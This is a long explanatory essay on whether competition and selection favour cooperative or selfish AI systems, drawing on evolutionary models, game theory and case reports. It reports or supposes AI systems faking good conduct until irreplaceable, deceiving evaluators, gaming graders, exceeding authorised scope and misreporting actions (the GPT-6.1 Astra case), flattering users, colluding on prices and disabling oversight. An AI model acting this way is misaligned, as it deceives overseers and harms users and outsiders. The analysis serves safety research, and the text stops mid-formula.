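# Do the routes to great power reward cooperative dispositions in AI systems?

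## What does it mean for a route to power to reward cooperation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly write software, handle business tasks and direct other AI systems with little supervision. Some could one day hold great power, enough that people, companies or governments would struggle to overrule them. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI systems, disagree about what such powerful systems would be like.

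Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competitive pressures on companies and militaries are likely to produce ruthless AI systems. Others answer that nobody gains much power without cooperating. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argued that cooperation is itself a strong competitive strategy, because a group that works together overpowers individuals who fight each other. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asked the underlying question of whether good values carry inherent disadvantages in a contest.

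Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Cooperative (or prosocial) behaviour benefits others but requires the agent to bear some loss or forgo some gain. A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to cooperate that does not depend on being watched, punished or repaid. "Competition rewards cooperation" could refer to the behaviour or the disposition, and to the period while an agent is gaining power or after it has gained it.

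### Three claims

Three claims hide in the phrase:

1. Cooperative behaviour pays on the way up. Systems that help others gain more influence than systems that do not.
2. The disposition itself gets selected. Systems that would cooperate unwatched and unrewarded do better than systems that only act the part.
3. The disposition lasts at the top, when nobody can punish or replace the system any more.

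A route to power can reward cooperative behavior in an agent that lacks a cooperative disposition. In one hypothetical case, a hospital group has several AI agents buy supplies, one for each ward. One agent pays suppliers on time, warns the other wards' agents about shortages and reports its own mistakes. The managers like this and give it more wards. After three years it does all the buying, the group has let its human buyers go, and most of the suppliers depend on its orders, so the managers can no longer replace it. It then starts to pay late and stops reporting its mistakes. The agent's disposition hasn't changed, because it was always disposed to cooperate only while the managers could replace it.

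The agent here was richly rewarded for cooperative behaviour but never had a cooperative disposition. A second hospital could go through the same three years with an agent that had the disposition and lost it later, perhaps when it retrained itself to cut costs. The two cases would look identical from outside but need different remedies. The first hospital needed better evidence about why its agent behaved well, while the second needed protection against later change. Conversely, a system could take power by force and still treat everyone well afterwards.

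Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make a similar distinction using a mathematical model in which human and AI populations affect each other's growth. They ask separately whether behaviour that benefits humans emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for humans to survive. The last question matters because, in their model, natural selection can favour some helpful behaviour while the human population still shrinks.

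### Why behaviour says little about disposition

Whoever rewards an AI system mostly has to judge it by what it does. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) work out what this implies for reinforcement learning. In this training method, a system tries actions and receives a score for the results, and training strengthens the internal computations that led to high scores. They consider which motives would earn the top score for a coding agent whose score is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from a second AI model.

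Several very different motives would lead an AI system to score well in training. A system could pursue the score for its own sake. Another could want something distant, such as power after its release, and treat a good score as a means to it. A third might have no overall aim, only a set of narrow habits such as passing tests and pleasing the user. All three would behave the same way in training. A system with the motive the developers intended may even score slightly lower than these. If some of the tests are faulty, it will fail them by faithfully doing what was asked, while the others find a way to pass.

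The motives lead to different behavior later. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that a system that seeks long-run power may disable oversight once it is in use, whereas one that cares only about narrow habits is unlikely to attempt anything so novel. Developers can try to tell the motives apart beforehand, for example by credibly offering the system high reward for doing something harmful. A system that pursues reward accepts the offer and so reveals its motive, but one that seeks influence after its release refuses, just as a cooperative system would.

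None of this makes a cooperative disposition improbable. Training stops well short of the best possible score, and many current AI systems probably finish it without ever trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores. Much of their conduct still comes from an earlier stage of training, in which they learn to imitate human text. A cooperative disposition could arise at that stage and survive, even if later training never favoured it over a good imitation of cooperativeness. The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out an AI system's own reflection on its aims, which may matter more than anything else. But the analysis does rule out inferring a system's disposition from the behaviour that training rewarded.

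### Selection without biology

A selection pressure is anything that makes systems with one trait more likely than others to be kept, copied or given resources. The biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) support the idea that a population can evolve even if its members only persist or disappear, without reproducing. This is a reason to count being kept in service as a form of selection.

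A short formula, the Price equation, keeps the accounts. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that amounts to this:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, for example 1 for a cooperative system and 0 for any other, and w is the number of copies a system leaves divided by the average number. The first term, a covariance, measures whether systems with the trait leave more copies. The second term, an average, measures how much the copies differ from their originals.

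If five of ten systems are cooperative, and each cooperative system leaves three copies while each of the others leaves one, then w is 1.5 for the cooperative systems and 0.5 for the rest. The covariance is 0.25, and the cooperative share rises from 50% to 75%, or 15 copies out of 20. If one in five of the cooperative copies then loses the trait when developers retrain it, the second term is −0.15 and the share ends at 60%. In biology, the second term reflects random mutation. For AI systems it can be large and deliberate, because developers redesign each version, and in Harris's model the AI systems design their successors. A trait can therefore become less common even when the systems that have it spread fastest.

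The covariance also shows when helping others brings no advantage. Suppose a cooperative system makes people richer and they respond by buying proportionally more of every AI system. Every system becomes more numerous, but their shares don't change. A central point in Lo and Zhao is that benefits that reach all AI lineages alike cannot favour the lineage that gives something up to provide them. For helping to bring an advantage, some of the return has to go specifically to the system that helped.

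Selection of this kind acts on AI systems at several points. Training strengthens some computations within a system and weakens others. Developers compare finished versions and release one. Customers run many copies of some systems and abandon others. People copy the instructions and designs of systems that did well. When many instances of a system share a memory, the notes they keep using shape what later instances do.

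*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this. Twenty agents, all running the same large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind current chatbots, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that the agent produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions copied from a highly profitable survivor and then altered.

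Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that charged agents for mistakes, and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged them for text. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none of them could have planned these changes. The second market did not charge for mistakes, but accuracy fell there because agents that write less also calculate worse.

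The researchers chose two traits they knew were linked, and arithmetic is very different from cooperation. But the same mechanism applies to cooperation. If nothing rewards it directly, whether it persists depends on the trait it happens to be linked to.

### Four routes, and who does the selecting

A route to power is a process by which an agent gains influence. Four routes cover most of what people have in mind when they discuss powerful AI.

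An AI system can gain power because developers and customers choose it, and they can consider its character as well as its results. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this to domestication. Breeders can favour docility and non-aggression, so even intense competition among dogs for a breeder's approval need not make them fierce. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly expects AI systems that people select for usefulness to be submissive or sycophantic, with no drive to dominate. But sycophancy differs from cooperation, because flattery often pleases people without doing them any good.

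The people selecting AI systems can also misjudge them. In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators wins a system more resources than its real ability would earn, evolution favours both ability and deception. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare, catastrophic failures.

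A system can also gain power by outcompeting its rivals, which doesn't require anyone to judge it. In Pilgrim's markets, a bankruptcy rule removed agents regardless of how they had treated others. Real markets have customers, so this route overlaps with being chosen. The two differ in whether someone can reject a system for its conduct even when its results are good. A firm that would prefer a more scrupulous system may still buy the one that keeps it in business. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" settings under human control and open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use this distinction until somebody defines measurable thresholds. Boudry and Friederich doubt that today's market is Darwinian in the worrying sense, but they agree that AI systems that "go feral"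 and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Rulers take a third route. They need others to carry out orders, supply money and put down challengers, and these supporters select rulers by staying or deserting. An AI system's supporters might be company staff, officials, soldiers or other AI systems. Supporters have reason to reward a ruler who is good to them. Whether they also reward one who is good to everybody else depends on how many supporters the ruler needs and what they care about.

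An AI system doesn't need anyone's approval to seize control. Defenders stop some attempts, so the systems that gain power this way are those capable and secretive enough to succeed. Concern for the people on the losing side does little to help an attempt succeed, and a system with much of that concern might never make one. Cooperation can still matter on this route, but mainly among the conspirators.

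A single system may take several of these routes in turn. The hospital's agent gained power because managers chose it, and later kept it because suppliers and wards could not do without the agent. A trait that helps at one stage may be useless or harmful to the system at the next.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why cooperation is hard. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, two AI agents from different firms might each maintain half of a shared database, for one day only. An agent cooperates by checking its half carefully, which takes effort and mostly benefits the other firm, and defects by skipping the checks. In each cell, the first number is the first agent's payoff and the second is the second agent's.

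| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second agent defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for the first agent either way, and the same holds for the second. Two agents who each maximize their own payoff end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

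Selection also favors defection, even if the players don't reason. Suppose a share p of a large population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and players are paired at random for a single game. Cooperators average 3p points and defectors average 5p + 1(1 − p), or 4p + 1, so defectors lead by p + 1 whatever the mix. In an evenly split population, defectors average 3 points and cooperators 1.5. If players who score more points produce more copies of themselves, the cooperators' share of the population shrinks.

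So a route to power rewards cooperation only if it adds something to this bare game. For example, it could add a manager who inspects the database and awards 3 extra points for careful checking. Cooperating now earns 6 against 5 when the other agent cooperates, and 3 against 1 when it defects, so even a selfish agent cooperates. When the inspections end, the original payoffs return and the selfish agent defects, while an agent with a cooperative disposition would keep checking its half. As long as the manager keeps awarding the extra points, nobody can tell the two agents apart by looking at the database.

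### Cooperation with whom?

The same table applies to two AI agents that set prices for rival sellers. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. Both agents do better when they cooperate (3 each) than when they both defect (1 each), and their customers pay for the difference. A cartel, a group of sellers that agree to keep prices high, is therefore cooperative among its members. This is a realistic possibility for AI systems too. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which two AI agents coordinated their prices with strategic guidance from a language model.

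Cooperating with other AI systems is therefore different from cooperating with humans, and one can come at the expense of the other. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test of AI capabilities at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even if these agents were helping one another, their actions did not benefit the people running the test or Hugging Face.

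The argument that cooperation wins among competitors applies to partners who need each other. It may well hold for a population of AI systems, but that would not settle whether humans would be among the partners.

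## Does market competition favour selfish AI systems?

Hendrycks made the best-known case that competition will produce selfish AI systems. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competitive pressure weakens the safety measures developers would otherwise take, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, careful developers cannot solve the problem alone. Some may build altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete them.

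### From natural selection to selfishness

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and differential success. Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because buyers want different things from them, and because a mixed group of systems usually makes better decisions than a single one. This expectation depends on AI capabilities spreading gradually among many developers. If one system suddenly became far more capable than all the others, there would be no rivals to select between.

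AI systems can inherit traits from earlier ones without being exact copies. Developers modify earlier versions, imitate competitors' products and train new systems on data that older ones produced. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse the designs and datasets that worked before.

Some AI systems last longer and spread further than others because they are accurate and cheap, but less welcome traits can also help, such as being hard to remove. Suppose a company uses two equally good systems. It could remove one in an afternoon, while the other runs its payroll, stock control and customer accounts. When the company next cuts costs, it will probably drop the first. The second then persists because it is hard to remove, even if neither system had any wish to survive.

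Hendrycks says a system behaves selfishly, even without malice, if it increases the spread of its own information, often in ways that harm others. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear, because the lions that carried it would have fewer cubs of their own.

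Hendrycks expects AI systems with weak scruples to have a similar advantage. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent never to get caught. The two agents usually behave alike, but the rival's can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. When such offences are profitable, the rival gains, and firms that would have preferred the law-abiding agent must eventually copy the rival or close.

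Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which systems learn their own internal rules from data. These systems perform better, but nobody fully understands them. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

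### Why the known exceptions may leave humans out

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, and biologists have identified several mechanisms behind it. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms will not protect humans from far more capable AI systems.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, who probably carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of the two parties, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Humans share almost none of an AI system's information, so r is close to zero and the benefit would have to be enormous relative to the cost. Hendrycks remarks that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and cows have gained little from being related to humans. AI systems share far more information with one another.

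Reciprocity favours helping those who can repay, so it gives AI systems a reason to help humans only while humans have something to offer. Group selection favours traits that help one group beat another, but a group of AI systems has no reason to include humans who slow it down. Loyalty within a group can also coexist with cruelty to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

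The points about reciprocity and groups apply only once humans have little left to contribute. Until then, AI systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and customers, and later systems inherit the traits that spread during that time. Hendrycks allows that AI systems may cooperate with one another. For simplicity, he often counts a system as selfish if it is generous to other AI systems but not to humans.

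### Blind selection and breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that the conditions are too undemanding to predict which traits will spread.

To show this, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space. It works like a graph with several axes, each for one feature of an evolving population, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, or how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Textbook natural selection occupies one corner. Empires lie far from it, because successful empires grow but have no offspring. So do most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate. AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways:

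| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, random changes | Deliberate and often large changes |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| What decides which variants spread | Blind conditions, such as hunger and predators | People who can foresee some of the effects |

Boudry and Friederich think the difference between blind and deliberate selection matters most. Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Breeders control the reproduction of dogs much more closely, so gentleness can spread even though the evolution of dogs meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the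 broad definition to show that AI systems evolve, then predicts that they will be selfish based on what blind selection has produced.

The comparison with breeding doesn't imply that AI will be gentle. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI weapons for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Breeding also leaves older instincts partly in place. Dogs still bite, as Boudry points out in a post about the pair's paper, and cattle still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. AI systems may be easier to tame because blind selection never gave them a survival instinct, though language models may pick one up from human writing.

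A separate argument for expecting selfish AI does not depend on evolution. Self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent system might pursue it whatever its designers intended. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) criticises this argument for relying on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. Boudry and Friederich's original paper sets the argument aside, so their reply to Hendrycks could succeed without answering it.

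### Can competition overrule the breeder?

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding, and argues in an appendix that competitive pressure leaves people little choice about which AI systems they select. Someone who breeds racing dogs for a living will breed for speed, whatever temperament they would like the dogs to have. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

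Boudry and Friederich reply that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

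Both examples depend on somebody noticing the danger and being able to punish whoever is responsible. Passengers hear about crashes and can choose another airline. For nuclear power, Boudry mainly credits public fear of radiation, so that example is better evidence for public pressure and regulation than for markets. But an AI system that quietly cheats its owner's competitors harms people who didn't buy it, and its owner may have good reason to buy more.

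Boudry and Friederich also concede that deep learning systems are harder to understand than aircraft or reactors. They answer that breeders have always worked without knowing the mechanism, as farmers did when they bred crops long before anyone had heard of DNA, although some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous. But people can tell that a potato is poisonous when it makes them ill, whereas an AI system that understands how people judge it might feign docility. Boudry and Friederich respond that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. Natural selection could be responsible only if each generation became slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and stopping the trend. This response supports their claim about evolution but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a catastrophe that deceptive AI causes in some other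 way.

Competition can also produce deception that nobody asked for. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent adapted individually, so this was closer to learning than to natural selection.

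The debate has led Friederich to worry less about evolution, though still about other dangers from AI, and Boudry to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry recounts how the argument then moved to the journal PNAS, where three biologists and AI researchers challenged the pair's more reassuring view.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selfish". A trait is selfish in the evolutionary sense if it helps its bearer's information to spread. An agent is selfish in the functional sense if it cares only about itself. Parents' love for their children is selfish only in the evolutionary sense, because it spreads the parents' genes but involves caring about someone else. A childless fertility doctor who works purely for money is selfish only in the functional sense, because the work spreads other people's genes.

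If people copy an AI system a million times because it cares about them, that system is like the parents, selfish in the evolutionary sense but not the functional one. Selection favours evolutionary selfishness almost by definition, since it favours whatever spreads. But Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about functional selfishness. To reach that conclusion, he also needs to show that caring about humans reduces the number of copies a system leaves. Boudry and Friederich make a related point about cocker spaniels. One could describe the breed's genes as manipulating people into copying them, but people's liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why the genes spread.

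The argument about weak scruples is meant to supply the missing premise. A system that cares only about itself can behave well when that benefits it and cheat when it doesn't, so it seems to have more options than a kind one. But a system that cares about humans could also break a rule for their benefit. It could even put all its resources into spreading until its rivals were no longer a threat, and help people afterwards. It would then match its selfish rivals, but people would get little help during the contest and would have to hope that the system still cared about them when it ended.

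### Could cooperative systems shut out exploiters?

Group selection may also be stronger among AI systems than Hendrycks allows. It favours cooperation because groups of cooperators do better than groups of exploiters, even though an exploiter does better than the cooperators in its own group. AI systems might be able to inspect one another's code and refuse to deal with exploiters. They would also have reason to give their own goals to any system they create, so exploiters might rarely arise by accident in a cooperative group.

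The usual objection is that selection between individuals works faster than selection between groups. The database game from the previous section, with the same payoffs, illustrates this. Agents are split into two large groups of equal size, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%. Each agent plays against random members of its own group and leaves copies in proportion to its points.

| Cooperators' share | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
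|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the more cooperative group | 90% | 84% | 75% | 63% | 48% |
| In both groups together | 50% | 59% | 64% | 59% | 47% |

Cooperators' overall share rises for two rounds, even though their share falls within each group, because the more cooperative group grows much faster. The exploiters in that group then catch up, so the gain is temporary unless something removes them or keeps them out.

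Inspection could help because it doesn't have to wait for whole groups to fail. Suppose inspection lets agents find a partner of their own kind in a share q of their games, and pairing is random in the rest. Cooperators then outscore defectors if q is greater than (1 + p)/(3 + p), where p is the cooperators' share of the population. The threshold is about 33% when cooperators are rare, 43% when they are half the population and 50% when almost everyone cooperates. So inspection needn't be perfect, but it has to improve as cooperators spread, because each remaining defector has more cooperators to exploit.

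AI systems may not be able to inspect one another well. Access to a system's code doesn't reveal its motives if nobody can interpret it, and the opacity of deep learning could hinder AI inspectors as well as human ones. An inspector would also need proof that the code it examined is the code that is running. Humans may also lose control to powerful AI systems before cooperative groups have had time to outcompete selfish ones. A very capable system might foresee the advantages of cooperation and cooperate without being selected to do so, but a group that excludes exploiters can also exclude humans.

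### Systems that decide how many copies to run

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) models AI systems that decide how many copies of themselves to run, whereas the arguments so far mostly treat AI systems as things that others copy. Its "strategic replicator" is a lasting lineage that has goals and a way of making decisions, controls a budget of resources such as computing power, and can start and retire copies. Lineages compete in a process that shifts capacity towards those with the best returns. The individual copies are temporary workers. If one shuts down to make room for a more productive copy, the lineage gains, so this kind of self-sacrifice doesn't show that the lineage cares about outsiders.

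Whether lineages cooperate also depends on how closely related they are. In one of Vallier's examples, sharing resources such as training data lowers a lineage's fitness by 0.15 and raises the recipient's by 0.40, so Hamilton's rule favours sharing only if relatedness is above 0.375. Exact copies (relatedness 1) and systems built on the same underlying model (0.5) therefore cooperate, while systems from developers who share little code (0.1) don't.

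Vallier's printed proof of the rule contains a small error. It gives altruists and egoists the same benefit, which cancels out and leaves altruists with only the cost. The rule itself is standard, and a corrected proof is short. If a share r of each agent's partners are of its own type and the rest are random, altruists receive help more often than egoists by r. Where b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it, altruists therefore have an advantage of r × b − c.

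Vallier suggests that compulsory disclosure of code would raise relatedness and so encourage cooperation. It might do so among AI systems, but humans' relatedness to AI systems would stay near zero, so the policy could strengthen the kind of alliance that Hendrycks fears.

Another of Vallier's results is that aligned systems, roughly those that act as people intend, die out exponentially in competition with unaligned ones. This result depends on the assumption that alignment is a competitive disadvantage. For example, if aligned systems start as half the population and their monthly growth rate is 5 percentage points lower, their share falls to about 23% after two years and 5% after five. If their growth rate were 5 points higher instead, the same equation would give them 77% after two years and 95% after five. Vallier lists three ways to avoid extinction: end the competition for resources,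 make aligned behaviour profitable, or restrict how systems can modify themselves.

Vallier also proves that nothing inside the model can guarantee the alignment of a system with unlimited power to modify itself, including its goals and the rules of selection. Vallier defines such a system as one that can get from any state to any other, so the proof shows that the system could leave an aligned state, but not that it would.

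### Who controls copying, and what they can see

Whether competition favours selfish AI systems depends largely on who decides which systems to copy. If people decide, selfishness spreads only when they want it, overlook it or would lose too much by rejecting it. If nobody decides, and AI systems copy themselves and fight over computing power, Hendrycks and his critics agree that ruthless ones are likely to win. If AI systems took charge of their own reproduction, Boudry and Friederich expect that they would plan their evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. That would remove one reason to expect selfish instincts, but the outcome would then depend on the goals the systems already had.

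People who control which AI systems get copied also need to know what they are copying. In Harris's model, people allocate computing power but cannot control the designs that AI systems propose for their successors. A system's long-run success depends on its descendants' performance as well as its own. People who pick the best system today are therefore also picking a designer of future systems, whose later designs nobody has seen. Harris suggests rewarding objective results, such as performance on a well-defined task, because a system can win over a human judge without being more capable.

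Objective tests protect only the qualities they measure. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged agents for text under a perfectly objective rule, yet accuracy collapsed. The market also left few lineages to choose from. In 8 of its 10 runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in a comparison condition where the researchers removed agents at random.

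Cooperation with humans faces a similar problem. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned behaviour slows an AI system's immediate growth but makes people better able to support AI systems. If that support isn't targeted accurately enough at the systems that earned it, selection favours purely self-directed behaviour. If it is, selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone. People may struggle to be that accurate even with the systems they use every day. A user can tell at once whether a chatbot is agreeable, but may take much longer to notice that it is confirming an unhealthy belief, the danger Heylighen expects from sycophantic AI.

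## What do developers and customers select for today?

People still choose which AI systems to build, release and buy, and customers' ratings of a model's answers feed into later training. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest analysing this use of human feedback as cultural selection on AI. Whether this selection favours cooperation depends on what people reward, and they don't all reward the same thing.

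### Holding back a more capable model

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, named two tests on which it did worse than the previous model, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

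*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. So at least once, a leading developer rejected a more capable model because of its conduct. This may be more than a single case, since OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it.

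But an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and OpenAI's customers would have been among the first people harmed. The decision is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a model that served customers faithfully but harmed other people.

The decision also doesn't show whether better-behaved models sell better. Comparing companies' revenues wouldn't settle that question, because their models also differ in price, speed and ability. A fairer test would offer customers two versions of one model that differ only in how often they cheat, and record which one they keep paying for. The answer probably depends on whom the model cheats, since customers have more reason to switch when it gives them fake test results than when it cheats their competitors.

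### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained and posted examples, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the problem to its training. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The results of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy yet and released the update.

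People therefore selected both for and against flattery within a few days. A rating takes a second and covers a single answer, so it rewards answers that feel good immediately. The complaints came from people who had seen many answers and discussed them with each other. The complaints worked because the flattery was blatant. Milder flattery might have earned nearly as many good ratings without anyone noticing a pattern.

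### Models tuned to win customers, voters and attention

OpenAI didn't intend to build a model that flatters people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined whether training models to win over an audience can also make them deceptive unintentionally. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: advertising real products, campaigning for real political candidates and writing social media posts about real news stories.

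El and Zou had a model write two messages about the same product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities, all played by another language model, GPT-4o mini, each chose one of the two. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the one that most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Finally, they tested the trained model against the original on products, candidates and stories that it hadn't seen, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

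The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate, in points above 50% | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

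El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. In one typical case of misrepresentation, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

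The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The relative increases also look large partly because the starting rates were low. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from about one post in 60 to one in 21.

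Deception also doesn't explain most of the success in sales. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, while its rate of misleading pitches rose by 0.3. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the other 5.6 points must have come from something else. By the same calculation, deception could explain more of the gain for Qwen's social media posts, up to about two fifths. So the experiments show that rewarding persuasion can make a model less honest as a side effect, but they are weaker evidence that dishonesty is what makes it persuasive.

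In 925 comparisons of sales pitches by Llama, human participants judged which pitch made them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained model's version 56% of the time. Customers usually can't check a pitch's claims until the product arrives.

### What a mixture of rewards produces

A model that faces both OpenAI's alignment tests and El and Zou's customers would sometimes earn rewards for good conduct and sometimes for bad. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out what selection favours in that situation.

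In the main example, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. Copies that made the rewarded choice multiply, and the others disappear. An individual copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, so it has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% obey the rule, so selection produces good conduct about as often as the environment rewards it.

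This result depends on all copies of a model succeeding or failing together. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model comes close to meeting that condition because it affects every copy at once. Individual customers who cancel their subscriptions don't affect every copy, so ordinary sales select much less strongly for hedging. Training that rewards only completed tasks doesn't select for hedging at all, and Brennan and colleagues find that the agents it favours fail as soon as conduct counts.

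### Can a careful agent displace a flattering one?

In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) asks when customers would abandon an approval-seeking AI system for one that tries to minimise harm. In the model, a village has two genies. Westly makes villagers feel that their wishes have come true, whether or not they have. Eastly thinks before acting, and may ask questions, suggest a different wish or refuse. It only does things that it scores as at least as good as refusing. Westly is an extreme case of training on approval, so no real system matches it exactly.

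Villagers occasionally compare how well the two genies seem to serve people, and tend to switch to the one that looks better. Lewis-Sandy makes five main assumptions:

- Villagers can eventually tell when a wish wasn't really fulfilled.
- They tell each other about it.
- The village never forgets a harm.
- Each villager hears a fair sample of everyone's experience.
- Wishes use up a shared resource, such as money or patience, that nobody replenishes.

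Eastly starts at a disadvantage, because Westly exaggerates its results and villagers who haven't tried Eastly underrate it. Word of mouth corrects both errors. If news about the two genies spreads equally well, and Westly's exaggeration counts as 1 unit, Lewis-Sandy's formula reduces to:

Eastly's apparent advantage = u + d − 1 − b + (a + b) × s

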